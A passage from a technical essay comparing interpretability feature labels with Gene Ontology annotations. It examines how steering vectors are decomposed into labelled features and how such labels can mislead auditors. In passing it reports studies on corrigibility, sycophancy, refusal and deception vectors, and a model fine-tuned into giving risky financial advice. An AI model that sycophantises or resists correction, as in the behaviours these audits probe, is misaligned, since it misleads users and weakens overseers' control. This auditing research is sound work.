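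An explainer normally writes each automatic label from the feature's own passages, not from other labels. It may make the same mistake in thousands of labels, but the errors don't compound as in the model above. Copying starts when people use the labels. EasySteer, a steering toolkit by Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025), uses Neuronpedia's programming interface to retrieve what they call "concept-specific" features. People can find a feature for a concept by searching the text of the labels, or by running example passages through the model and seeing which features become active. A steering vector that somebody picks by label search inherits any error in the label, and a second catalogue that lists the vector under the concept's name would pass the error on.

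Papers also publish feature labels. Tatsat and Shater, whose monitor predicts when an AI agent needs a tool, present readable labels as an advantage for audits. Their main tables give each feature's layer, number and label, and an appendix covers the labelling procedure. Feature 106,054 in layer 23 of one model is "legal and formal language" in one table and "legal / formal policy language" in another. The change is small, but someone worried about company policies would read the two labels differently. In the other model, the number 10,969 appears at both layer 40 and layer 53, each time with a label about passwords. Each layer has its own dictionary, so features that share a number are normally unrelated. The match may be a coincidence, a result of how the dictionaries were trained, or a copying error, and the tables alone don't show which.

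### Popular genes and sticky names

Haynes, Tomczak and Khatri (2018), in *Gene annotation bias impedes biomedical research*, measured how unevenly annotations are spread over human genes. They used the Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes:

$$G = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |x_i - x_j|}{2n \sum_i x_i}$$

Here $x_i$ is the number of annotations for gene $i$ and $n$ is the number of genes. The result is 0 if every gene has the same number and approaches 1 if a single gene has them all. Between 2001 and 2017, human annotations in GO grew from 32,259 to 185,276, and the coefficient rose from 0.25 to 0.47. The calculation leaves out genes with no annotations, so the real inequality is greater. Haynes and colleagues simulated different patterns of growth, and the closest match was one in which genes that start with many annotations gain a growing share of new annotations.

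They explain the growing inequality as a loop. An experiment produces a list of hundreds of genes, researchers look them up in a database, and they follow up on the ones that are already well annotated. The follow-up studies then add more annotations to the same genes. In their data, the number of papers linking a gene to a disease had no correlation with the strength of the gene-expression evidence (−0.003) and a weak one with the gene's existing annotations (0.110). This explanation is less certain than the inequality itself, because a correlation of 0.11 leaves most of the variation unexplained and there are good reasons to study some genes that expression data would miss.

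More recent counts still show that some genes have far more annotations than others. Ryan and colleagues found one gene, *transforming growth factor beta 1*, under more than 1,000 GO terms and another under two, while 611 protein-coding genes had no annotation. Heavily annotated genes also distort the statistical tests that biologists run on gene lists, because they appear under so many terms.

A labelling pipeline treats features more equally, since it can label them all by the same procedure. The bias enters later, when people choose which features to examine closely. One of the five top features for predicting tool use in Tatsat and Shater's second model has the label "high-freq common words, punctuation". An auditor looking for signs of danger would skip it. The label may be accurate, but if it is wrong, the error will go unnoticed because such a dull label discourages testing. People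 are likely to run most steering experiments on features with striking labels, such as honesty or deception.

A name can also stay in use after later evidence shows that it is too narrow. Ryan and colleagues give the example of tumor necrosis factor, which researchers named after seeing it kill tumours under particular experimental conditions. Later work found roles in immune defence, inflammation and cell death in many tissues, and in signalling between brain cells, but the name still directs attention to tumours. A feature label has a similar weakness if the explainer is given only the passages that activate the feature most strongly. The label is then based on those passages, as the protein's name was based on the first experiments, and it can draw attention away from what the feature does at lower strengths.

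### Old files

In the three years up to July 2025, GO added 768 terms and withdrew 4,173, about a tenth of the vocabulary. Some terms are withdrawn because they are redundant, and others because they are mistaken. *The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2023* (Aleksander, Balhoff and colleagues, 2023) describes a protein that its discoverers had identified as interleukin-14, an immune signalling molecule. An erratum later showed that they had misread the gene, and GO removed all seven terms that mentioned interleukin-14.

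These corrections help only people who use the new files. *On the influence of several factors on pathway enrichment analysis* (Mubeen, Kodamullil and colleagues, 2022) summarises a study by Wadi and colleagues of the web tools that biologists use to interpret gene lists. The number of pathways and processes in major databases doubled between 2009 and 2016, but most of the published analyses they examined relied on outdated definitions. Current definitions might have produced different results. GO now asks anyone who publishes an analysis to cite the exact release, and it keeps old releases so that others can repeat the work.

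Feature labels can go out of date in more ways than gene annotations can. Someone may relabel the same features with a better explainer, train a new dictionary for the same model, or update the model while keeping the old dictionary. A date alone would not distinguish these cases. To repeat a label-based audit, a reader would need to know the model version, the dictionary, the explainer and its prompt, and the collection of text. The particular passages also matter, at least for the scores, since van der Ben and colleagues found that a new random draw of examples changed how features ranked by score. Even if a catalogue stores all of this, an auditor can easily lose it by copying only the label into a report.

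### When language models describe genes

Biologists have also tried language models on a task very close to feature labelling. Given a list of genes from an experiment, the model proposes a function they share, much as an explainer proposes what a set of passages has in common. Aleksander and colleagues (2025) note that several groups have done this and that evaluating the results is the difficult part. For now they recommend established statistical methods, which rank GO terms by how well they describe the list.

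One check would be to give the model a random list of genes. If it confidently names a function for genes that have nothing in common, its confidence about a real list is weak evidence that the function is correct. Researchers could test feature labels the same way, by mixing passages from unrelated features, marking tokens at random, and counting how often the explainer reports no theme. The explainer may well name a theme anyway, because a prompt that asks what the marked tokens have in common implies that they share something.

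In a GO trial, language models drafted definitions for new terms, and several curators evaluated them. Some definitions were plausible but subtly wrong, and only the more expert curators noticed. A person or another model judging whether feature labels sound right may miss similar errors. GO has since deployed an agent that combines a newer model with strict validation software, and was still evaluating it in late 2025. GO does not yet accept deep-learning predictions of a protein's function from its sequence, because they are not precise enough.

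### Evidence codes for feature labels

Evidence codes began as a GO convention and spread. *Standardized description of scientific evidence using the Evidence Ontology (ECO)* presents a shared vocabulary for them, which UniProt and several other databases have adopted. Feature catalogues could use something similar with as few as three grades:

| Grade | What somebody did | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
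| Read from activations | An explainer summarised passages on which the feature is active | A guess about when the feature is active |
| Tested on held-out text | A judge used the label to predict activity on new passages, including inactive ones | The label's accuracy on that kind of text |
| Confirmed by intervention | Researchers added or removed the feature and measured the model's output | The feature's influence on that output, at that layer and strength |

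The grades are not strictly ordered, because a feature might reliably push the model towards legal language when researchers steer with it even though its label predicts its activity poorly. GO has a similar distinction among its experimental codes. "Inferred from expression pattern" rests on when and where a gene is active, and "inferred from mutant phenotype" rests on what happens when the gene is altered. A label read from activations is closer to expression evidence, but an auditor who wants to predict the effect of steering needs something like mutant evidence.

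An intervention code should also name the output that changed. When Tatsat and Shater set their ten highest-ranked features to zero in one model, the monitor's estimate of whether a tool was needed reversed in four of ten cases. They did not test whether the model itself would have called a tool, which they leave to future work. Removing ten features together also does not show that any one label is right.

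GO's electronic annotations carry more documentation than a bare feature label. According to EMBL-EBI, each has an evidence code, a reference that describes the method, and details of the source. An equivalent record for a feature label would include the explainer, the passages, and the score, along with the number and kind of inactive passages used to compute it. Anyone who later found a fault in one explainer could then find every label it produced.

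However, strict standards leave gaps. *How far can you borrow?* tests what happens when biologists interpret genes from a little-studied species using annotations from a better-known one. Only 30 of 111 reference species had enough experimental annotations to use. Even for those, dropping the non-experimental annotations reduced the average similarity to the correct results from 0.68 to 0.42. An auditor who accepted only labels confirmed by intervention would likewise have to leave most of a decomposition unlabelled. This may be an improvement for absence claims, because the auditor can see that an unlabelled feature hasn't been checked but might be reassured by a weak label.

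### Where the comparison breaks down

A gene exists independently of any database, so laboratories can study the same gene decades apart, and experimental annotations from more than 185,000 publications can accumulate in one place. Feature 106,054 exists only in one dictionary for one layer of one model. Tatsat and Shater caution that feature identities may drift with the model checkpoint and the SAE's training recipe. If so, much of the evidence for a label stops applying when someone retrains the model or the SAE.

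Biologists can transfer evidence between related genes because those genes descend from a common ancestor, although biologists dispute how reliably function is preserved. Features in two separately trained dictionaries have no common ancestor. Researchers can match them by comparing their directions or the passages that activate them, but such a match shows only that the features are similar. Many of the wrong enzyme annotations probably arose from copying names on the basis of similarity.

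Features are much easier to test than genes. Finding out what a protein does can take months in a laboratory, but anyone with the model and the dictionary can run new passages through a feature, or steer with it, using only some computing time. An auditor therefore has less reason than a biologist to trust a stored label, and can use it to decide which features to test again.

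## Breaking a steering vector into labelled features

An auditor reads only the labels a decomposition ranks highest, so a bad decomposition can mislead even if every label is accurate. According to the 2024 post *Extracting SAE task features for in-context learning*, there is "no canonical way" to turn an arbitrary vector into a combination of features. The common methods can give quite different lists for the same vector.

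### Ranking features by cosine similarity

The simplest method compares the direction of the steering vector with the decoder vector of every feature:

$$\cos_i = \frac{v \cdot d_i}{\lVert v \rVert\,\lVert d_i \rVert}$$

Taking the cosine similarity between the steering vector and each feature's decoder vector doesn't need the encoder, and the result can be negative, so the auditor also sees what the vector points away from. But these similarities don't add up to the vector. If the decoder vectors for *legal text* and *contracts* have a cosine similarity of 0.8, a vector made only of *legal text* will also score 0.8 on *contracts*, so the list will have two entries for one component.

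It is also hard to know what counts as a high cosine. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) uses a relative of the SAE, trained on a model before and after fine-tuning, to find what the fine-tuning changed. In a Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, the feature most responsible for the bad behaviour was the one closest to known persona vectors, with cosines of 0.171 for a "toxic" persona and 0.175 for a "refusal" persona. The best match among 100,000 random directions in a space of that size would be roughly 0.07, so the match is probably not due to chance. Yet a cosine of 0.175 accounts for only 3% of a vector's squared length, so even the top feature leaves most of the vector unexplained.

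Random directions are also a weak baseline, because real features are concentrated in some parts of the space. *Many Are My Names* (2026) instead uses random features from the same dictionary. It studies how steering with single features moves a model along a difference-in-means axis for its assistant persona. Any feature with a high cosine similarity to the axis will move the model along it, whatever the later layers do. The paper therefore uses the random features to fit a line that predicts movement from cosine similarity alone, and credits a feature only with movement beyond what the line predicts.

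### Passing the vector through the encoder

An SAE already has an encoder for computing coefficients, so why not use it?

$$c = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,v + b_{\text{enc}})$$

Mayne and colleagues tried this with a vector for corrigibility, a model's willingness to let people correct or change it. They made the vector from multiple-choice questions, such as whether the model consents to being less helpful to users who don't pay. The model was the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B, and the dictionary was a public one with 16,384 features. For comparison, they also encoded a vector of zeros. These were the features with the highest values:

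| Feature | Corrigibility vector | Zero vector |
|---|---|---|
| 4888 | 95.04 | 89.06 |
| 15603 | 36.34 | 35.94 |
| 12695 | 22.64 | outside the top five |
| 7589 | 18.89 | 19.80 |
| 2350 | 11.35 | 10.74 |
| 15471 | outside the top five | 11.84 |

Everything in the right-hand column comes from the encoder's bias, because a vector of zeros contains nothing. The left-hand column is nearly the same. Features 4888 and 15603 were also the top features for the vectors of six other behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and hallucination. An auditor would learn almost nothing about any of these vectors from the two features' labels, which mainly reflect the SAE.

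The bias dominates partly because steering vectors are much shorter than the activations the SAE was trained on. Making the vector longer doesn't solve the problem, because it would still lack the default component that ordinary activations have whatever the text. In the direction of feature 4888, this component is strongly negative, and the encoder has learned a large positive bias to cancel it. Subtracting one average activation from another to make the steering vector removes this component, but the encoder still adds the bias.

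The corrigibility vector does affect the values in the table. Feature 12695 is outside the zero vector's top five, so its value there is at most 10.74, and the steering vector raised it by at least 11.9. Feature 4888 rose by only about 6. An auditor could subtract the zero vector's values and rank features by the increase. For a feature active in both cases, the increase is just the dot product of its encoder row with $v$, so this is another ranking by similarity. Subtraction also can't recover features that the encoder has set to zero.

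### When less of one feature looks like more of another

Those zeros are the more serious problem, because a difference in means contains negative amounts of whatever is stronger on the negative side. Mayne and colleagues encoded the two sets of corrigibility prompts separately and found that 51.2% of the features active on either set were more active on the negative prompts. Among the 100 features with the largest differences for each of the seven behaviours, between 44 and 58 had negative differences. A standard encoder cannot give these features negative coefficients, so its list omits about half of what separates the two sides.

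The missing half can also come back under other names, much as a lack of slang showed up as *legal text* in the honesty example. Feature 14004 is strongly active on the negative corrigibility prompts and inactive on the positive ones, so the steering vector points away from it. Feature 3517 is rarely active on either, but the two features have a cosine of −0.82. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that the vector were exactly minus one unit of feature 14004, with all directions scaled to length one. Then

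$$v \cdot d_{3517} = -\,(d_{14004} \cdot d_{3517}) = -(-0.82) = 0.82$$

The encoder's rows usually point in similar directions to the decoder vectors, so the encoder would output zero for feature 14004 and a large value for feature 3517. Feature 3517 is a clear example of a spurious component. Checking the fit wouldn't reveal the error either, because 0.82 units of feature 3517 account for 0.82² = 67% of the vector's squared length.

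RNA sequencing has a milder version of this problem. It measures each gene's share of total expression, so a large fall in one gene's expression makes the others appear to rise. Biologists can usually correct for this by assuming that most genes did not change, but a decomposition has no similar reference point.

*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) found that "dense" features, which are active on more than a tenth of all tokens, tend to come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. The same pattern appeared in different models and types of SAE. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) explains it by solving the simplest case, an SAE that encodes a single number. The best SAE uses one feature if the number is usually zero, but two opposite features if it usually isn't, because a feature's activation can't be negative. Such pairs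 disappear in SAEs that allow negative activations.

A pair of exact opposites would do little harm if their labels were also opposites, since an auditor would learn the same thing from "less formal" as from "more casual". But some dense features don't seem to have a fixed meaning. Sun and colleagues describe a pair in Gemma 2 2B that separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. They steered with the pair and asked a judge which of the two features the new text resembled. The judge was unsure in 4% of cases when it saw examples from the same context and in 71% when the examples came from other contexts, so a short label for either feature would be wrong most of the time.

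Mayne and colleagues also ask whether a steering vector has a single correct interpretation. Adding the vector will reduce feature 14004 if that feature is active on a text, but might switch on feature 3517 if feature 14004 is inactive. So feature 3517 can be spurious as a description of where the vector came from and still matter when someone uses the vector to steer on a different kind of text. They leave this possibility to future work.

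### Choosing a few features that fit

Another option is to throw away the encoder, keep the dictionary, and look for a small number of features whose weighted sum comes close to the vector:

$$\min_{c}\ \Big\lVert v - \sum_i c_i d_i \Big\rVert^2 \quad \text{with at most } k \text{ nonzero } c_i$$

This is called sparse approximation. Finding the exact answer is too slow for a large dictionary, so researchers use greedy methods, which Google DeepMind's *[Full Post] Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* describes in detail. Matching pursuit picks the feature with the largest dot product with the vector, subtracts that feature's contribution, and repeats on what is left. Because features overlap, adding new ones can make earlier coefficients wrong. Gradient pursuit therefore readjusts the coefficients of all the chosen features each time it adds one.

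There is no encoder bias here, so a vector of zeros gets an empty list. The sign problem depends on the implementation. DeepMind's version sets negative coefficients to zero, so for the vector made of minus one unit of feature 14004, it would select feature 3517 or something similar. A version that allows negative coefficients would correctly give feature 14004 a coefficient of minus one. With a real vector, it would still select either less of one feature or more of another, depending on which fits slightly better.

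A greedy method also picks the largest components first, and these may not be the ones an auditor cares about. *Extracting SAE task features for in-context learning* applies gradient pursuit to task vectors, which make a model perform a task such as translation without any examples in the prompt. In some cases the first 30 or so features were dense and the task-related features came after them, so an auditor who read only the top ten labels would have missed the task.

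The post's solution was to start from the encoder's coefficients and tune them until the steered model did the task well, with a penalty that pushed most of them to zero. This cut the list from about 100 features to between 8 and 15, many of them clearly about the task. The tuned vectors often worked better than the originals, which is useful for anyone who wants a better vector but should worry an auditor, because it shows that tuning changed the vector. The post rates the method's faithfulness to the original as low. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning* (Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues, 2025) later reported features that by themselves can make a model perform a task, but finding such features is a different aim from listing everything in a given vector.

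Results on Phi-3 Mini, a small open model from Microsoft, suggest that the success of a decomposition can depend heavily on the behaviour being steered. For a refusal direction, gradient pursuit picked out two features that both seemed to be about refusing or apologising. A different sparse approximation algorithm gave the same two, as did taking the difference between average feature activations on harmful and harmless prompts. The two-feature version worked at least as well as the original direction. Agreement between methods is some of the best evidence an auditor could hope for, but the test was small, and using more or fewer than two features gave worse results.

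The results for sycophancy were much less clear. The three features chosen for that vector were active on answers that were sometimes wrong, on repeated phrases, and on the point in a multiple-choice question after the answer. The reconstruction steered less effectively than the original, and on two Gemma models no small set of features reproduced the effect. The vector came from multiple-choice questions, so the multiple-choice feature may be a real but unintended component. Alternatively, the dictionary may have had no good feature for sycophancy, and the algorithm selected from what was available.

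DeepMind also compared gradient pursuit with the encoder on ordinary activations. The two methods mostly agreed on strongly active features, but their values for weak activations were barely correlated. The choice of method may therefore matter more for claims that a steering vector lacks a feature, which depend on small coefficients, than for claims that it contains one, which can rest on a large coefficient.

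### Encoding both sides and subtracting

Mayne and colleagues suggest a way to avoid both of the encoder's problems, which is to encode the original activations and do the subtraction afterwards:

$$c_i = \frac{1}{|A_+|}\sum_{a \in A_+} f_i(a) \;-\; \frac{1}{|A_-|}\sum_{a \in A_-} f_i(a)$$

The encoder now receives only ordinary activations, which its bias is suited to, and a coefficient is negative whenever a feature is more active on the negative side. Feature 14004 would get its negative coefficient, and feature 3517 would get one close to zero. *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent* (2026) uses the same differences to build persona vectors, keeping only the top features. However, it multiplies the differences by the encoder's rows instead of the decoder vectors, so it produces a new steering vector rather than a reconstruction of the usual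 one.

The auditor needs the original texts for this method, or at least the activations, and a published vector may come without either. The SAE's errors matter too. Write each activation as its reconstruction plus an error, average over each side, and subtract. The decoder's constant offset cancels and leaves

$$v = \sum_i c_i\, d_i + (\bar e_+ - \bar e_-)$$

where $\bar e_+$ and $\bar e_-$ are the average errors on the two sides. Suppose activations have length 100 and the SAE misses 20% of their squared length. Each error then has length 45. If the steering vector has length 10, the errors on the two sides have to cancel almost completely for the decomposition to be any good. Random errors will mostly cancel with enough examples. But if the dictionary has no feature for something that differs between the two sides, the error will differ in a systematic way, and collecting more examples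 won't help.

DeepMind tried this on GPT-2 XL with a vector about weddings. The vector was the difference between the activations on "I talk about weddings constantly" and on the same sentence with "do not" added. The researchers encoded both sentences and steered with the difference between the two reconstructions. This worked notably worse than the original vector at medium strengths, and slightly better at low and high ones. Nearly all the non-dense features looked interpretable, but steering got much worse when the researchers kept only the interpretable features of the positive sentence.

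Subtracting three to five features that were strongly active at the end of the negative sentence supplied much of what was missing and drastically improved the vector. These features seemed to be about the word "constantly", and the researchers could not explain why subtracting them helped. An auditor reading labels would surely have put the wedding features first and skipped the "constantly" ones. The same researchers had a much cleaner result with an anger vector, where a single anger feature steered better than the full vector.

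### Why one vector has several decompositions

Take three features in a flat plane, *slang*, *legal text* and *academic prose*, with directions of equal length at 120 degrees to each other. The three directions add up to zero, so

$$-\,d_{\text{slang}} = d_{\text{legal}} + d_{\text{academic}}$$

"Less slang" and "more legal text and more academic prose" both describe the same vector perfectly, so no measurement of the vector could decide between them. To choose, the auditor would need other evidence, such as the texts on which the features are active.

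This happens whenever a dictionary has more features than the space has dimensions. Gemma 2 2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions, and the dictionary that Mayne and colleagues used has 16,384 features. There are therefore at least 14,080 independent ways to change the coefficients without changing the sum. Asking for few features narrows the choice, but perhaps less than one would hope. A standard result on sparse approximation says that a combination of features is the only one that sparse if the number of features in it is less than

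$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\mu}\right)$$

where $\mu$ is the largest cosine between any two features, ignoring the sign. Features 14004 and 3517 alone make $\mu$ at least 0.82, which brings the limit down to 1.11. The guarantee then covers only vectors made of a single feature. A list of ten features might still be the only good one, but the theorem no longer promises it.

The dictionary is another source of variation, because SAE training starts from random numbers. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in this random start. SAEs with 131,000 features, trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of them. They conclude that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" and not a complete list of the features the model uses. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026)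 aims for two training runs to produce nearly the same features and coefficients, apart from their order and sign.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and found that the average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, which is more reassuring. Features that almost never reappeared contributed little to the reconstructions, and their labels tended to be about word fragments, capital letters or punctuation. The 75% and the 30% come from different models, dictionary sizes and matching rules, so they don't contradict each other. Gerasimov and colleagues counted two features as the same if their cosine was at least 0.7. That is a loose threshold for an audit, because at a cosine of 0.7 one feature accounts for only 49% of the other's squared length.

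Taken together, the unstable features still filled much the same part of the space in each run, and only the way the SAE divided it up was different. An auditor could therefore decompose a steering vector with several dictionaries. If *legal text* appears in every decomposition, the claim that the vector contains it no longer depends on one random start. If one dictionary gives *legal text* and another gives *formal letters* and *official notices*, a claim about the region they share is safer than a claim about any of the three labels.

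### The part of the vector without labels

If the auditor scales the reconstruction $\hat v$ to fit as well as possible, the share of the vector's squared length that is left in the remainder $r$ is

$$\frac{\lVert r \rVert^2}{\lVert v \rVert^2} = 1 - \cos^2(v, \hat v)$$

If the cosine between the vector and its reconstruction is 0.7, then 1 − 0.49 = 51% of the vector's squared length has no label. The honesty vector in the earlier example had a *formal tone* component of 0.3, which accounts for 9% of its squared length. The unlabelled 51% could contain five more components of that size at right angles to each other, and any of them could matter to the auditor. Even at a cosine of 0.9, the unlabelled 19% could contain two. Such a decomposition therefore can't show that the vector contains nothing else, however harmless the labels are.

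Squared length is a poor guide to influence, though. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) compared refusal vectors made by three methods. The vectors had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42, but they worked through largely the same connections inside the model. Cheng and colleagues could also set 85% to 96% of a vector's entries to zero and keep most of its effect.

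In the same study, some vectors were unreadable through the logit lens at the layer where the researchers added them. The logit lens translates a vector into the words it would make more likely if it went straight to the model's output. One refusal vector for Gemma 2 2B gave only meaningless tokens at first, but gave words such as "prohibition" and "forbidding" after the model's attention heads had transformed it. The study covered only refusal, and the logit lens is not a feature dictionary. Still, an auditor who decomposed such a vector into features might find only odd labels and dismiss it as noise.

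### Training a dictionary on the differences

If steering vectors are unsuitable input for an ordinary SAE, researchers can train an SAE on steering vectors instead. Hiramatsu and colleagues collected activations from a positive and a negative set of responses, paired each positive activation with the most similar negative one, and took the difference within each pair. This gave them many small steering vectors, one per token, on which they trained an SAE with only 16 features. Its decoder has no constant offset, so every reconstruction is purely a sum of features.

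They labelled the features from steered output, not from passages that activate them. A judge compared answers to ten instructions with and without steering, and described the difference. They then discarded features whose labels were irrelevant to the positive set, poorly predicted steering's effect on new instructions, or repeated another label. Between 2 and 7 of the 16 features remained, depending on the model, layer and dataset. One dataset contrasted biomedical answers with general ones, and the other unsafe responses with safe ones.

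After rescaling the difference-in-means vector to a typical length, Hiramatsu and colleagues reconstructed it closely, with an average cosine of 0.96 and a remainder of only 8%. But the reconstruction used between 9 and 14 features, including several that had failed the filter. The share of the vector with trustworthy labels is therefore smaller than 92%, and that share is what matters for a claim that something is absent from the vector.

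To test whether the features were purer than the plain vector, they steered with each on 128 instructions and had a judge name the main concept that the steering introduced. The score is the average similarity between those names, so a vector that always introduces the same concept scores high. They also ran a control for the filter, since discarding inconsistent features is bound to raise the average. For this they picked 16 of the small steering vectors at random and put them through the same labelling and filtering. The numbers in brackets show how many candidates survived:

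| Data | Model and layer | Plain vector | SAE features | Random differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical | Qwen2.5-7B, layer 13 | 0.185 | 0.331 (4) | 0.209 (3) |
| Biomedical | Qwen2.5-7B, layer 20 | 0.205 | 0.329 (4) | 0.187 (2) |
| Biomedical | Llama 3.1 8B, layer 15 | 0.176 | 0.455 (2) | 0.249 (1) |
| Biomedical | Llama 3.1 8B, layer 23 | 0.143 | 0.406 (4) | 0.389 (2) |
| Unsafe | Qwen2.5-7B, layer 13 | 0.504 | 0.438 (7) | 0.549 (2) |
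| Unsafe | Qwen2.5-7B, layer 20 | 0.241 | 0.423 (5) | 0.230 (1) |
| Unsafe | Llama 3.1 8B, layer 15 | 0.193 | 0.551 (6) | 0.276 (2) |
| Unsafe | Llama 3.1 8B, layer 23 | 0.155 | 0.291 (4) | none |

The SAE features beat the plain vector in seven of the eight settings. The exception was the "unsafe" vector at layer 13 of Qwen2.5-7B, where the plain vector was already consistent because it was almost entirely about cyberattacks rather than unsafe behaviour in general. When the researchers repeated the training with a different random start, the SAE features scored higher in this setting too (0.574 against 0.505).

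The control shows that the filter accounts for some of the improvement. Random differences that passed the filter beat the plain vector in five of seven settings, even though they required no training. The SAE features beat the random differences in six of the seven, and many more of them passed the filter (36 against 13). On this evidence, the SAE's main advantage is that it produces more usable candidates.

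The list still depends on choices that have little to do with the steering vector. With 128 features instead of 16, the number of surviving features in one setting rose from 7 to 33 and the concepts became narrower. Singular value decomposition, a standard way to find the main directions in a set of vectors, gave features that were about as consistent but had different labels. In one setting, the SAE's labels were about disruption, grooming, hacking and explosives, while singular value decomposition found only the word "online". Hiramatsu and colleagues do not claim their decomposition is the only correct one.

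Their most useful result for auditors is that the "unsafe" vectors had SAE components related to refusal in all four combinations of model and layer, with labels such as "Claims the request involves illegal or unethical activity". With a different random start, this held for three of the four. Someone building an "unsafe" vector would not want it to contain refusal, and someone reading its name would not expect it to. A likely cause is that the unsafe responses follow harmful requests. The model may represent such a request as something to refuse even while processing an answer that complies, and the difference in means would include that representation. When the researchers removed a refusal component and steered again, the behaviour shifted in the direction the label suggested, mainly at the earlier layer of each model.

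### Removing a component and measuring again

A removal test takes one direction out of the vector and compares the effects of the two versions. For a component $d$ of length one,

$$v' = v - (v \cdot d)\,d$$

If the component has no influence on the behaviour, steering with $v'$ should have the same effect as steering with $v$. If the behaviour changes, something along that component's direction influenced it.

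The labels correctly identified an unintended component of DeepMind's wedding vector. The two sentences used to build the vector had different lengths, so the researchers had padded the shorter one with spaces, and the decomposition found features for spaces. Removing two of these directions from the original vector made it steer better, as expected. Most audits won't have a known cause like the padding to check the labels against.

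The removal test is less informative about whether the label is right, because it can seem to confirm a component that isn't there. An auditor might believe that the earlier vector, made of minus one unit of feature 14004, contains feature 3517. Removing the direction of feature 3517 takes away 67% of the vector's squared length, so the behaviour will probably change a lot. The auditor will take this as confirmation, even though the vector never contained feature 3517. It would help to test the competing explanation too, by removing feature 14004 and checking whether that accounts for the change better.

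Rescaling causes a different problem because it strengthens whatever remains in the vector. Hiramatsu and colleagues restore the vector to its original length after removing a component, so that both versions are equally strong. If the removed component had a cosine of 0.5 with the vector, everything else in it becomes about 15% stronger, and a change in behaviour might come from that extra strength. Removing an unrelated component of the same size, with the same rescaling, would show how much change to expect from this alone.

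If removing a component changes nothing, the result is also ambiguous. Another feature might carry the same information, the coefficient might be too low for the component to matter, or the test might measure the wrong behaviour. An auditor can also only remove components that the decomposition has found. To support a claim that a vector lacks something, it may be better to remove every labelled component and steer with the remainder, at its original size and then at higher strengths. If the remainder has no effect on the behaviours of concern, that is decent evidence about those behaviours, and it doesn't depend on any label being correct.

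## Testing whether a kind of label appears more often than chance

Suppose an auditor reads the labels of a vector's top fifty features and finds five about safety, such as *refusing harmful requests* or *deception*. Whether five is a lot depends on how many safety features could have made the list. If a tenth of the dictionary were about safety, a random list of fifty would contain five on average. Biologists have the same problem with lists of genes and usually use an enrichment test, which compares the observed count with the count expected by chance.

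### The hypergeometric test

The standard test treats the list as a random draw from an urn. The urn is the background set, meaning all the features that could have entered the list. If it holds $N$ features, $K$ of them about safety, and the auditor draws $n$ without putting any back, the probability of getting exactly $k$ safety features is

$$P(X = k) = \frac{\binom{K}{k}\binom{N-K}{n-k}}{\binom{N}{n}}$$

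The p-value is the sum of these probabilities for the observed count and all higher counts. This test is the same as a one-sided Fisher's exact test.

In an invented example, the dictionary has 16,384 features and 160 of them have safety labels. But only 2,000 features are ever active on the kind of prompt that produced the vector, and 120 of those have safety labels. The auditor can run the test with either background:

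| | Whole dictionary | Features active on such prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Background set | 16,384 | 2,000 |
| Safety-related | 160 | 120 |
| Expected among fifty | 0.49 | 3 |
| Probability of five or more | 0.00012 | 0.18 |

Five safety labels would turn up by chance in about one in 8,000 lists if the background is the whole dictionary, but in more than one in six if it is the active features. The vector, the decomposition and the labels are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the background set. Bringing the probability below 0.05 would take only three safety labels with the whole dictionary as background, but seven with the active features.

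The correct column depends on how the auditor made the list. If the auditor encoded both sets of texts and subtracted, any feature inactive on both has a coefficient of exactly zero and could not have entered the list, so the background is the 2,000 active features. If the auditor ranked features by cosine similarity, the choice is less clear, because any of the 16,384 decoder vectors could in principle rank near the top. But a vector made from conversations with an assistant will probably resemble features for such conversations more than features for, say, chemical formulas, so a test against the whole dictionary might show only what kind of text the vector was made from.

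The hypergeometric test also needs a cutoff, and choosing the top fifty is arbitrary. Gene set enrichment analysis (GSEA) avoids the cutoff by using the whole ranked list. Going down the list, a running total rises at each member of the category and falls at each non-member, with steps sized so that it ends at zero. The score is the total's largest distance from zero, and shuffling shows how large a score chance would give. GSEA can detect a category whose features all rank slightly above average even if none reaches the top fifty, which would be useful for claims that a category is absent. In practice, it is not clearly the better test. Mubeen and colleagues reviewed 12 comparisons of enrichment methods and found that results for both GSEA and the simpler list-based tests were inconsistent across comparisons.

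### Wrong backgrounds in published biology

*Multiple sources of bias confound functional enrichment analysis of global -omics data* (Timmons, Szkop and Gallagher, 2015) describes three ways a background can be wrong. The measuring technology covers some kinds of gene better than others. Some genes on the chip never give a usable signal. Each tissue also uses only some of its genes, so any list of genes from muscle will appear enriched for muscle functions.

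The technology problem can be measured before anyone runs an experiment. Compared with the genome, one widely used chip has too many genes linked to "acetylation" (p < 7 × 10⁻⁵¹), and a competing chip has too many linked to "mutagenesis site" (p < 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶). Timmons and colleagues say that every such chip is heavily enriched for hundreds of categories in this way. A dictionary has a similar bias, because the SAE's training text and size determine how many features each topic gets.

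One published example is a study of human muscle before and after bed rest. The researchers ran about 40,000 t-tests without correcting for multiple testing. At a threshold of 0.05, that would give about 2,000 hits even if bed rest had no effect. They then tested the resulting list for enrichment against a general database. Metabolism and protein pathways ranked highest, which the researchers took as a sign that the list was sound. But muscle uses those pathways heavily, so a list of false hits from muscle could have produced much the same result. In the other example, 657 genes from the livers of obese people were enriched for liver functions.

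Timmons and colleagues report that in their own work, correcting the background tends to weaken or remove such results. They recommend publishing the background list with every analysis and not relying on marginal p-values, such as 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁴. The p-value of 0.00012 in the invented audit would count as marginal.

### Features that are easier to select

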